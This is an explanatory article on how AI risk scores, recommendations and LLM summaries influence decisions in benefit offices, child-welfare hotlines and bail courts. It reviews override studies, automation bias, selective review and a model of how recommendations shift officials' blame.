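# How AI models influence incentives and decisions inside institutions

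## Where AI enters an institution's decisions, and what counts as influence

Public bodies, courts and companies use AI models in much of the work that leads up to a decision. Some are statistical models that take in facts about a case and return a score, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date. Others are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can answer questions, summarise, classify and draft in ordinary language. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot are products built on LLMs. In most offices a person still makes and signs the final decision, often with a suggested answer in front of them. A model can change what the institution does by picking out the case, assembling the file or suggesting the answer.

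### A benefit claim, step by step

A disability benefits office, for example, selects some claims for closer review, gathers and summarises evidence, makes a recommendation, decides, writes out its reasons and, if the claimant objects, hears an appeal.

No large office can examine everything, so it must first select which cases to examine. A model can score each claim for the risk of error or fraud and rank the riskiest first. FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026) reports that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the US agency that pays for much public health care, receives four to five million bills a day and has roughly 500 fraud investigators. It runs about 250 models daily to flag suspicious billing. With at least 8,000 bills per investigator per day, the models in practice determine which ones a human looks at. The US tax authority likewise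 uses machine learning to rank returns for audit. A case that a model ranks low usually goes through unread, so no official gets the chance to disagree with the ranking.

The official next needs evidence, and software can search old records, pull out the relevant documents and list what is missing. If it overlooks a hospital letter, the official may have no reason to suspect that the letter exists. An LLM can then condense the file into a page. *The Best Public Sector AI May Be the AI People Barely Notice*, by the trade association techUK, describes this use in assessments for long-term care. The software reads documents from several professionals and produces a first interpretation, which the assessor can accept, challenge or rewrite. techUK believes this leaves the assessor in control. Formally it does, but the assessor now starts from an interpretation instead of the documents.

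A model can also recommend an action, such as paying the claim, refusing it or asking for another medical report. An official accepts or rejects the recommendation, or in a fully automated system it takes effect directly. An LLM can then draft the letter explaining the decision. Because it can write a fluent letter for either outcome, a well-argued refusal is now weaker evidence that an official reasoned their way to it. On appeal, a model can sort the objections, summarise the file again and draft a reply. If the second official reads the same summary and sees the same score as the first, the second review repeats much of the first, though the claimant hoped for a fresh one.

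Real systems often span several of these steps. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, a tool named Automated Decision Support helped cut the average time to process a claim from 141 days to 81, according to FedTech. The department reported 94% accuracy for individual issues and 83% for whole claims. That gap is about what one would expect if a typical claim contained three issues, errors were independent, and one error made the whole claim count as wrong (0.94³ ≈ 0.83). Both figures measure the combined work of staff and software, and neither shows how the same claims would have been decided without the tool.

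### Prediction, recommendation, decision

A prediction is an estimate of a fact or a future event. "There is a 30% chance that this claimant has misstated her income" is a prediction, and later evidence can show how accurate such estimates are. A recommendation names the action to take. To get from 30% to "refuse", somebody has to weigh the harm of paying a person who does not qualify against the harm of turning away one who does. Two offices could make the same prediction and reasonably recommend opposite actions. A decision is the act by which an authorized person or system changes the claimant's position.

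People tend to call all of this "the algorithm", which hides the value judgement in the middle. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates four settings, ordered by how much the institution relies on the algorithm:

1. The official gets no information from an algorithm.
2. The official gets a prediction and decides what to do with it.
3. The official gets a prediction and a recommendation, and still decides.
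4. Rules based on the algorithm dictate the outcome.

According to Albright, an algorithm's effect depends on how the institution made decisions before adopting it and how it makes them afterward. Studies that show a model outperforming people often compare an office without an algorithm to one where the algorithm decides everything, but in practice humans usually make the final decision. Other studies compare no algorithm with some form of algorithmic advice, which combines the effect of the new prediction with the effect of being told what to do. Albright uses a change in Kentucky's bail rules to separate the two, and finds that recommendations changed judges' decisions independently of the predictions.

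LLMs blur the distinctions in the middle of this list. An official who asks only for a summary may get back a page that ends "the evidence does not support the claim", which is in practice a recommendation, even though nobody configured the tool to make one.

### What fixes a model's behaviour

Model behaviour means what a model tends to output for given inputs. Several people have a hand in it, usually in different organisations.

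The developer chooses the training data. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool used in more than 40 US counties, adds up whole-number weights for nine risk factors, and its developers derived those weights from about 750,000 past observations, according to Albright. Patterns in the old cases, including who got arrested, therefore carry into the new scores. An LLM learns from a far larger and more varied body of text, and its developer then adjusts it with further training (fine-tuning).

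The organisation that deploys an LLM can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the person using the tool usually never sees. It could make a policy choice in one line of that prompt, such as "Treat undocumented income as a reason for further review". The user's own prompt can also influence the output. In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, Oliver Marsh (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reports small-scale tests with the kind of prompts officials might write. Changing the minister's name, the source of an argument or the phrasing sometimes changed the LLM's assessment of the evidence. Marsh did not set out to measure how often this happens, and he had to guess at the prompts because real ones are hard to get.

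With a scoring tool, the threshold at which the recommended action changes matters as much as the model. Suppose that of 1,000 claims, 80 score above 0.5 and 200 score above 0.3. A manager who lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 120 recommended refusals without any change in the model or the claimants.

### Influence as a comparison

A model's influence is the difference between the decisions an institution makes with it and those the same institution would have made without it. The number offices most often have is instead how frequently officials agree with the tool.

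Say that the tool recommends refusal in 200 cases and officials refuse 190 of them. The agreement rate is 95%, and it is tempting to conclude that the tool is running the office. But suppose the officials would have refused 150 of the 200 anyway. Then the net effect is 40 extra refusals, or 20 percentage points (a refusal rate of 95% instead of 75%). Change the last assumption and the influence changes while the agreement rate stays put. All the figures here are invented:

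| Office | Refusals recommended | Refused with the tool | Refused without it | Agreement | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 190 | 150 | 95% | 40 more refusals (20 points) |
| B | 200 | 190 | 190 | 95% | none |
| C | 200 | 100 | 20 | 50% | 80 more refusals (40 points) |

Office C ignores its tool half the time and is still the one whose decisions the tool changes most.

Even the net figure can understate how many people are affected. In Office A, officials paid 10 claimants against the tool's advice. If they would have refused all 10 without the tool (perhaps its output drew attention to a document that helped the claimants), then 50 claimants lost a payment because of the tool and 10 gained one, so the tool changed 60 outcomes even though the net figure is still 40. The table also covers only the 200 cases in which the tool recommended refusal. It doesn't show the tool's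 influence on claims it recommended paying or never sent for review.

The 40 extra refusals might be mistakes, or they might be ineligible claims that tired officials used to approve without much scrutiny. Judging whether the influence is good requires separately checking the cases against the rules.

The column headed "refused without it" is difficult to fill in because nobody can observe the same official deciding the same claim both with and without the tool's output. Estimating those refusals requires comparable cases that officials decided without seeing the output, for instance because the office hid it in a random share of cases.

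An override is a human decision that departs from the model's recommendation. The override rate alone doesn't show whether the human is really in charge, though institutions cite overrides as proof of human control and critics cite their rarity as proof of the reverse. Office A's override rate of 5% is equally consistent with a good tool used by careful officials and a poor tool used by officials who just click "accept". Albright cites several studies in which decision-makers frequently overruled the advice they got, so deference is not universal.

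Automation bias means accepting a machine's output, or overlooking a problem it didn't flag, when available evidence should have prompted doubt. Marsh quotes the public-administration scholar Medaglia, who divides it into errors of commission and errors of omission. An official makes an error of commission by refusing a claim because the tool reported no medical certificate, when the certificate is in the file. If the tool raises no concern about a claim and the official therefore fails to notice that two documents contradict each other, that is an error of omission. Override rates are particularly poor at catching errors of omission, since the official had no warning to reject. Because the definition depends on the available evidence, an official who checks 190 files, finds the tool right in each and follows it every time shows no automation bias.

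### How common these uses are

The most detailed official count comes from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House and collects a yearly inventory of their AI "use cases". The 2025 inventory lists about 3,600. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% increase over 2024, across 41 agencies. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports a 105% increase, across 56 agencies. Its increase is larger because it uses a lower 2024 figure of 1,757, while FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* gives 2,133.

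Some of the growth reflects changes in reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which a spokeswoman attributed to changed reporting, with no major change in actual use. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 entries were in pilot or deployment, by Global Government Forum's count. Use cases are also an awkward unit to count, because a single one can have many users. Veterans Affairs lists 367, including systems that help process benefits, according to *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems* (Oliverio, 2026), and its internal chatbot alone has over 95,000 users. At the Social Security Administration, 17 uses, about half its list, support service delivery and benefits processing.

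Evidence from other countries is rougher but points the same way. IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work* reports that 87% of the 175 Australian agencies surveyed by the National Archives in late 2025 used AI. Head Topics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy* reports that 27% of respondents to Britain's 2025 civil service survey estimated that AI saved them at least an hour a week, as did 57% of those at the science and technology department. According to The Irish Times, an Irish government paper describes adoption as uneven and mostly for drafting, summarising and processing documents.

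### What the registers miss

Public registers tell outsiders that a tool exists, what it is for and often who supplied it. Britain's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, had 59 records in May 2025 (Data in government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025) and 125 by the time *Designing transparency for government AI* appeared on the OECD's AI site in 2026. It covers tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public", according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The official *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives, as one example, a score that helps a department determine who is eligible for benefits.

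The American test used to be similar. In 2024 agencies had to give details of tools affecting rights or safety that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. For 2025 the government narrowed this to "high-impact" tools that serve as "the principal basis" for an outcome. Office A's tool, with its 20 points of influence, could easily fall outside the new definition, because any official there can truthfully say that the principal basis was the file. The practical change looks modest so far. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found that 85% of those previously in the stricter category stayed there, while 32 dropped out, more than half of them on the ground that they were not the principal basis for a decision. But the scope of the category is still changing. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the federal personnel office advised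 in August 2026 that tools supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably do not count as high-impact.

Drafting and summarising are the most common uses of AI, and they leave the least record. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report first drafts of briefings and summaries of long reports collectively, as a type of use, unless the particular use is high-impact. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) describes National Archives guidance that exempts federal staff from records-retention rules when they use AI for "personal convenience". In Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), a minister replied that the British government collects no data on what share of its answers to parliamentary questions officials research or draft with AI.

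The US inventory also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact entries lack some of the risk information that OMB requires. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that Australia's information regulator looked at 23 agencies with legal power to automate decisions and found four that disclose doing so. Some of the other 19 may not use the power, but it is mostly impossible to tell from the public record.

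Even a complete entry lacks the information that would help most in judging a tool's influence. OMB's form for high-impact tools has fields for testing before deployment, independent review, staff training, monitoring and appeals. It has no field for how often officials override the tool or how their decisions compare with those they would make without it.

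## What officials do with risk scores

The US inventory form has no field for how officials respond to a tool, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who gained access to particular offices. They have mainly studied decisions about whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect and whether to release a defendant before trial. Officials make many of these decisions, often in minutes, and the agencies keep records of what happened afterwards. The results differ a lot from place to place. Caseworkers in one Colorado county explained away nearly every score that conflicted with their own judgment. Bail judges in an eastern city responded to the algorithm, but when they overruled it, most of them predicted less accurately than it did.

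### How a score gets to the person deciding

The child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a scoring tool in August 2016. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, describes how it works. When someone, perhaps a teacher, phones in a concern, the call worker notes the allegation and can also look up the family in the county's records, which hold hundreds of items on matters such as past welfare cases and criminal history. Few people could review all of this systematically for each call, so the county wanted a tool to condense it.

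The software runs two models for every child in the family. One predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home, the other whether someone will report the child again. The software converts each prediction to a score from 1 to 20 and displays only the family's highest score from either model. A family in which one child scores 17 and three score 4 is shown as a 17. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the screen also shows a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. Without the flag, the worker is free to "screen in" the report, which sends a social worker to the family, or to "screen out" the report, which closes it.

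The score could change a decision by leading the worker to read a part of the file they would have skipped, or by swaying them in a case they were unsure about. The flag influences the decision by making one of the two options more trouble than the other.

Offices differ in when officials see the score, whether it comes with a recommended action, and whether officials need permission to ignore it. In Douglas County, Colorado, a team discusses the report and forms a view before seeing the score. Bail judges in the eastern city get a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation that follows automatically from the two scores.

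### Teams that had already made up their minds

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest look at officials using scores. Douglas County randomly decided which screening teams could see the score, and videotaped 52 meetings. The researchers transcribed the 41 usable recordings, which covered 207 reports. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. They reviewed the family's history, read the new allegation, discussed it, and then opened the score if they had access to it.

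When the score matched a team's view, the team said so and went on to the next family. The researchers saw no team question such a score. Scores in the middle of the range mostly annoyed people. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the predicted share of children at each score who would leave home within two years, which was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20. A team could have used those percentages to set its own threshold, but the researchers saw no team do so.

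Teams discussed the score in most depth when it differed from their own assessment, and they mostly talked about what was wrong with it. Some of their complaints were fair. The model uses historical records and leaves out the current allegation by design, so a child's injury yesterday doesn't affect the score. Other complaints were guesses, such as caseworkers' assumption that a parent's criminal record raised the score, when this model doesn't use parental criminal records. One team closed a report that scored 19, reasoning that the family's problems were old and the county had already looked into them.

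The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, both towards more investigation. One team had planned to close a report of physical abuse, but reconsidered some ambiguous cuts after seeing a score of 16. Another saw a score of 20 on a report of sexual abuse and asked colleagues to add the report to an investigation already under way. In a larger randomised trial of the same tool, as Eiermann and colleagues describe it, staff with access to scores were also slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, and no less likely to close low-risk ones.

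This is unusually direct evidence of influence, because the transcripts record what a team thought before it saw the score and what it decided afterwards. But team members knew the score was coming and sometimes made a game of guessing it, so it may have shaped the discussion a little before anyone opened it. They also knew that researchers would study the recordings, and the tool was new.

The study's transcripts are better evidence than its regression. The researchers found no significant relation between scores and decisions, but the margin of error is wide. A ten-point difference in score could correspond to odds of investigation anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 times as high.

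### A modest effect that may have faded

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States, using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each pairing one child with one report. The county introduced the tool in December 2021, but because of a technical constraint, only teams that met in the morning could display the score. Each team had an hour for up to four reports. It could close a report, send it for an informal assessment or open a formal investigation.

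The study reports that access to the score led teams to take up fewer low-risk reports, but not fewer higher-risk ones, and to move some of the cases they did take up to the informal track. It also reports that these effects appeared mainly in the early months and then weakened, even though staff seemed to open the tool more often over time. The study offers three possible explanations. Staff may have learned how the tool ranks families and no longer needed the reminder, they may have been opening the score and ignoring it, or the predictions may have become less accurate.

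All of this is plausible, but the evidence is shaky. After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, which is the opposite of the headline result. With the full set of controls, the estimated reduction for the lowest-risk reports is 3.7 percentage points with a standard error of 2.3, which is compatible with no effect. A fair comparison would test whether the gap between mornings and afternoons changed when the tool arrived. The paper's abstract describes that design, but its discussion of limitations says the design was impossible because unreliable timestamps made it hard to tell morning sessions from afternoon ones throughout the period. None of the tables breaks the effect down by month, so the only evidence that it faded is the paper's written description. Vaithianathan works at the Auckland research centre that helped build the Douglas County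 tool, though modest effects are not what a developer would hope to find.

The screen showed each score with a colour, from green to red, and the county chose not to specify what a team should do at each colour. Haim and Vaithianathan compared children just on either side of each colour boundary, whose predicted risk was nearly the same. They found no effect at most boundaries, but teams were more likely to investigate cases just inside red than cases just inside orange. Some staff seem to have taken red as a recommendation to investigate.

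### Catching a wrong number

An override rate doesn't show whether a team is ignoring good scores or bad ones. An accident in Allegheny County gave researchers a way to tell the difference. In the months after the tool launched, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the models' inputs, so the screen sometimes showed a different score from the one the model should have produced. Most of the errors were small. The episode is valuable because nobody could ethically run such an experiment on real children.

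Fogliato and colleagues compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. They studied 12,680 reports from before the launch and 10,946 from after it, leaving out calls that the law requires the county to investigate. Staff did respond to the tool. The share of reports screened in rose from 65% to 77% among those whose correct score called for a mandatory flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest. They found no comparable shift between 2015 and early 2016, so a general trend probably doesn't explain the change.

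The workers used their own judgment, though, and avoided errors of omission. They screened in reports that should have had a flag at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. When the displayed score was too low, they were more likely to investigate than when the same correct score was displayed. Those investigations also led more often to services for the family or a reopened case, so the workers' suspicion was often well founded.

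An earlier version of the analysis (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) gives a sense of the size of the difference, although its rates don't match the later ones because it used differently selected cases. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others.

The evidence on errors in the other direction is thin, because only 41 reports carried a mandatory flag by mistake. Workers screened these in more often than unflagged reports, and the families were less likely to end up with services. Both differences are consistent with the flag leading staff to open unnecessary investigations, but neither is statistically significant.

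The errors affected only families with something in their records, because a false zero changes nothing for a family whose true count is zero. The workers could see those records. This doesn't undermine the finding that staff used more than the score, but the study can't show how well they would spot an error that left no such trace. Fogliato and colleagues also point out that many of these workers had learned to read the raw data before the tool existed, and they leave open whether someone hired afterwards would do as well.

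### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Bail is a better test of whether officials improve on a working algorithm, because the law gives judges a narrow aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a mid-Atlantic city where judges may consider only the risk of "misconduct", meaning that a defendant misses court or gets arrested again before the case ends. The judges saw the two scores and the recommendation described above. They responded to the recommendation, and release rates dropped sharply at the point where it switched from release to detain. But they also overrode it often, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

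In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

This is hard to know because a judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether that person would have come to court if released. The same problem affects any office that sees results only for the people it approves.

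Suppose a judge releases 70% of her defendants, and 18% of those she releases go on to commit misconduct. (These numbers and the ones that follow are invented.) Comparing her decisions with the algorithm's actual recommendations would be unfair, since a stricter judge tends to see less misconduct simply by releasing fewer people. The authors therefore hold the release rate fixed. They look for the risk score below which the algorithm would also release 70% of defendants, and ask how much misconduct that group would commit:

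Effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among those she releases − misconduct rate among those the algorithm would release at the same release rate

If she overrides the algorithm only because she prefers to release more or fewer people, she still ranks defendants as it does, and the difference is zero. A positive difference means she ranks them less accurately than the algorithm does.

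The second term is hard to estimate because the judge detained some of the people whom the algorithm would have released. Counting misconduct only among those who were released could mislead, since judges may well have detained the riskier ones. But the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of people. For example, among people below the cutoff, one judge might release 80% and see a misconduct rate of 12%, while another releases 90% and sees 14%. Extending that line to an imaginary judge who releases everyone below the cutoff gives an estimate of 16% for the whole group, including the people in jail. The judge in the example, at 18%, therefore does two points worse than the algorithm.

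The estimated share of judges who do worse than the algorithm depends on extending that line. Without it, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about every detained defendant. The results were similar across several methods of extrapolation and several definitions of misconduct. They were also similar within groups of defendants by race, age and seriousness of the charge, which makes it less likely that the judges were skilfully pursuing some other goal.

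The 90% is a share of judges, so it doesn't mean that nine in ten overrides were wrong. The benchmark is a hypothetical system in which the algorithm releases people automatically at each judge's own rate. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the same judges do better with the algorithm than without it.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. They seem to differ in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of a defendant who, according to police, had committed a serious violent offence while on release, the worse judges became much more likely to detain low-risk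 people in other cases, but misconduct did not detectably change.

The findings about these judges and the Allegheny call workers are compatible, though they seem to support opposite views of human review, because the two studies measured different things. The call workers did well at noticing that a tool had malfunctioned, while the judges did badly when compared with a tool that was working. The same official could easily do both. The call workers also knew the allegation itself, which was highly relevant and the one thing their tool left out.

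### Following the advice that fits

The Douglas County teams accepted scores that matched their own judgment and looked for faults in those that didn't. This resembles selective adherence, in which officials follow a model's advice more readily when it matches what they already believe. Selective adherence becomes a serious problem when those beliefs are stereotypes.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias and for a tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a social group. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that should have made them doubt it. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, gave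 the same result and also varied whether the advice fitted a stereotype. Participants followed it more readily when it did, and again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor the stereotype effect.

That last result is hard to interpret. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes, and the researchers suspect that this had made them more careful than usual. The null result on automation bias also doesn't rule out excessive trust in algorithms, since people who trust an algorithm and an expert equally may trust both too much.

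Evidence from real decisions is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite 2019 work by Albright in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and the racial gap in detention grew. In Allegheny County, Fogliato and colleagues found no such difference in how workers treated the scores. Before the county introduced the scores, workers selected 68% of reports involving Black children for investigation and 59% of other reports. Afterwards they selected 62% and 53%, so the gap stayed at nine points. If the county had investigated only the reports with the highest scores, the gap would have been 15 points.

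### Why one office defers and another doesn't

Whether it is reasonable to override a score depends partly on what the score leaves out. The child protection scores leave out the current allegation, which is what officials have to decide about, so disregarding them is often reasonable. A bail score covers much of what is relevant to the one risk a judge may lawfully consider, so a judge needs a better reason to override it, and most of the judges didn't have one.

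Timing probably matters too. The Douglas County teams saw the score only after they had argued their way to a decision in front of colleagues, and finding fault with a score is easier than reopening the argument. This is an inference from comparing places that differ in many other ways. Experiments on asking people to decide first have had mixed results, according to Fogliato and colleagues.

Officials may also follow a recommendation because of the consequences of rejecting it. Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, and argues that the recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, which could include blame if it goes wrong. Allegheny's flag discourages disagreement more crudely, by requiring workers to talk to a supervisor if they want to ignore it. But the flag can't fully explain their decisions,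 because when it failed to appear on reports that should have had one, workers screened those reports in just as often. Fogliato and colleagues note that most of those reports still showed fairly high scores. They also suggest that working with the tool may have made staff pay more attention to families' histories in general. If so, the tool influenced decisions even when its output was wrong, and a log of overrides would not show that influence.

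Haim and Vaithianathan describe a dilemma for managers. An optional tool may have little effect, and giving it more means building it into a policy or rule. They suggest that agencies consider a middle course, in which staff investigate every high-risk report unless the team records a reason not to. Whether that is wise depends on who overrides the tool. By Angelova and colleagues' estimates, a city that banned overrides in bail decisions would reduce misconduct overall but lose the benefit of judges who beat the algorithm. Restricting only the weaker judges would be better. But the two groups have similar demographics, politics and years of experience (the better judges are much less likely to have worked in law enforcement), so telling them apart takes an analysis like the one above.

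### Choosing whom to look at

A score can also determine which people an office deals with at all. In Allegheny County, the share of reports that workers screened in changed fairly little, from 63% to 57%, because staff can investigate only so many families. The bigger change was that high-scoring families got more visits and other families got fewer, although a person made every decision.

Benefit offices face the same limit when they choose claims for review. Suppose two groups of claimants each make 1,000 claims, and 50 claims in each group contain an error. A model sends 200 claims from group A and 100 from group B to staff, and within each group its picks are no better than chance. The staff then decide every claim correctly. (All the figures are invented.)

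| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims with an error | 50 | 50 |
| Sent for review | 200 | 100 |
| Errors found | 10 | 5 |
| Correct claims held up | 190 | 95 |

The office's records make it look as if group A makes twice as many errors as group B. In group A, 190 people waited for money they were owed or had to find documents, compared with 95 in group B. Staff missed most of the errors in both groups because they never saw those claims. If the office trains its next model on the errors it found, that model will probably rate group A as even riskier.

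Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used a model to pick out claims for staff to check. The claims are for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people on low incomes. The Guardian's *Revealed: bias found in AI system used to detect UK benefits fraud* (2024) reported on an internal analysis, which found that the model wrongly selected people from some groups more than others. The department replied that the tool does not replace human judgement and that a caseworker always looks at the available information. That reasonably answers a worry about wrongful refusals but not about uneven selection, since a caseworker can clear a claimant only once the review has begun. The department could test how much the selection matters by having staff also review some claims chosen at random, without telling them which claims the model picked. It could then compare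 how many errors each set contained, and who had to wait.

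## How a recommendation changes the blame an official faces

A score can influence an official by giving her new information or by determining which cases reach her. A recommendation can also change her decision without giving her new information, because it affects the blame she faces if the case goes badly. She can point to the advice if she followed it, but if she rejected it, she has to explain why she trusted her own judgment instead.

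The best evidence comes from Kentucky, where Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The state calculated defendants' risk the same way throughout, but in June 2011 the legislature added a recommendation for most defendants. Judges already had access to the risk predictions, so the recommendation was the main thing that changed.

### Bail by telephone

Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, worked out a risk score and telephoned a judge to describe the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge decided in a few minutes, without meeting the defendant and before any prosecutor had reviewed the case.

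The score came from a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A new charge on top of a pending case added seven points, for example, and a previous felony conviction added one. The officer converted the score to a level of low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). Judges heard the level but not the score.

The new law, which took effect on 8 June 2011, recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Albright calls this "lenient bail", and calls detention or a demand for money "harsh bail". The law made no recommendation about high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed with a recommendation had to give a reason, but saying "flight risk" to the officer was enough.

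### What each mistake costs the judge

A judge who releases the wrong person makes a visible mistake, while a needless detention stays hidden. As McKay notes in *Who decides?* (2025), an explainer published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, this may push judges towards harshness, and lenders and psychiatric staff are in much the same position. The hidden mistakes can still do a lot of harm. McKay describes a Kentucky man who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he couldn't pay $7,500.

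Albright turns this into a formula. She assumes that judges care about damage to their reputation, and that they choose whichever option has the lower expected cost to them. The judge is then harsh if

c_d / c_m < p_m / p_d

where

- c_d is the cost to the judge if she sets money bail and the defendant stays in jail;
- c_m is the cost to the judge if she grants lenient bail and the defendant commits misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest);
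- p_m is the judge's estimate of the chance of misconduct under lenient bail;
- p_d is the chance that the defendant stays in jail if she sets money bail, which is below 1 because some people can pay.

Rearranged, the condition is p_d × c_d < p_m × c_m, so the judge is harsh when that has a lower expected cost than leniency. The formula has no term for a defendant who pays, is released and then commits misconduct, because Albright assumes that nobody blames a strict judge for that.

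As an invented example, suppose that c_d is 1, c_m is 10, p_m is 0.15 and p_d is 1. The left side is 1/10 = 0.10 and the right side is 0.15, so the judge sets money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends leniency for this defendant. If he commits misconduct, the judge can say that she followed the recommendation, so c_m falls to 5. The left side becomes 1/5 = 0.20, which is more than 0.15, so she releases him even though she still thinks there is a 15% chance of misconduct.

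With p_d at 1, this judge used to be harsh towards any defendant whose risk was above 10%. The recommendation raises her cut-off to 20%, which helps defendants whose risk is between 10% and 20%. In this example, it would not help a defendant with an even chance of raising the money, because p_d would be 0.5, the right side would be 0.30, and the judge would still set money bail.

Albright can also use the formula to test why recommendations matter. If they matter only by conveying a prediction, the Kentucky law should have changed nothing, since judges could already hear the risk levels. If they reduce the blame for certain mistakes, lenient bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk ones.

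Conversely, when a tool recommends the harsh option, an official who rejects that advice risks more blame than if there had been no advice. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), McLaughlin and Spiess point out that bad outcomes often trigger audits, and that a decision tends to look worse to an auditor if it went against a recommendation. Their example is a doctor who departs from an algorithmic standard and then has to defend a malpractice claim.

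### What happened after June 2011

Albright first uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk cases with the change for high-risk cases over the same months. Anything that made judges more lenient in general, such as crowded jails, should affect both groups and cancel out. In the cases that now carried a recommendation, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31%, an increase of about 50%. High-risk cases showed no similar rise.

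The 50% is an upper bound on the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required the officer to mention the risk level, which had been optional before June 2011. Some judges may therefore have started hearing predictions and recommendations at the same time, and the 50% includes both effects.

In her other design, she compares only defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. A defendant who scores 13 is barely different from one who scores 14, but after June 2011 only the first came with a recommendation of leniency. Lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. The recommendation doesn't account for all of that gap, because the judge also heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other, and defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law,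 when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points, an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants scoring 14 who were given lenient bail.

This estimate has the same weakness, because some judges may not have heard the risk levels before the law. To estimate how many, Albright uses the other cut-off, between low and moderate risk. Defendants on both sides of it got the same recommendation after June 2011 and none before, so a larger gap there after the law would suggest that more judges were hearing the levels. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If all judges responded to the levels in the same way, they must have been using them in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9/9.9 ≈ 0.80).

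At the cut-off between moderate and high, the label alone could add at most 8.1 points (6.5/0.80). The label was new in the remaining 20% of cases, so it could account for up to 1.6 of the 6.2 points (20% of 8.1). That leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of 30–40%.

| Cases | Lenient bail without the recommendation | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | about 15 points (50%), an upper bound |
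| Misdemeanours with a score of 0 | 66% | about 15 points (22%) |
| Near the moderate–high cut-off | 16% | 6.2 points (40%), an upper bound |
| Near the same cut-off, corrected | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 points (30–40%) |

The 50% and 30–40% figures cover different defendants, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of the correction. The last two rows are directly comparable, and the correction makes only a modest difference there.

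The second row is the most persuasive evidence that recommendations do more than convey predictions. These defendants faced a minor charge and had none of the checklist's risk factors, so a judge would have known they were low risk without the officer saying so. Yet lenient bail became about 15 points more common for them too.

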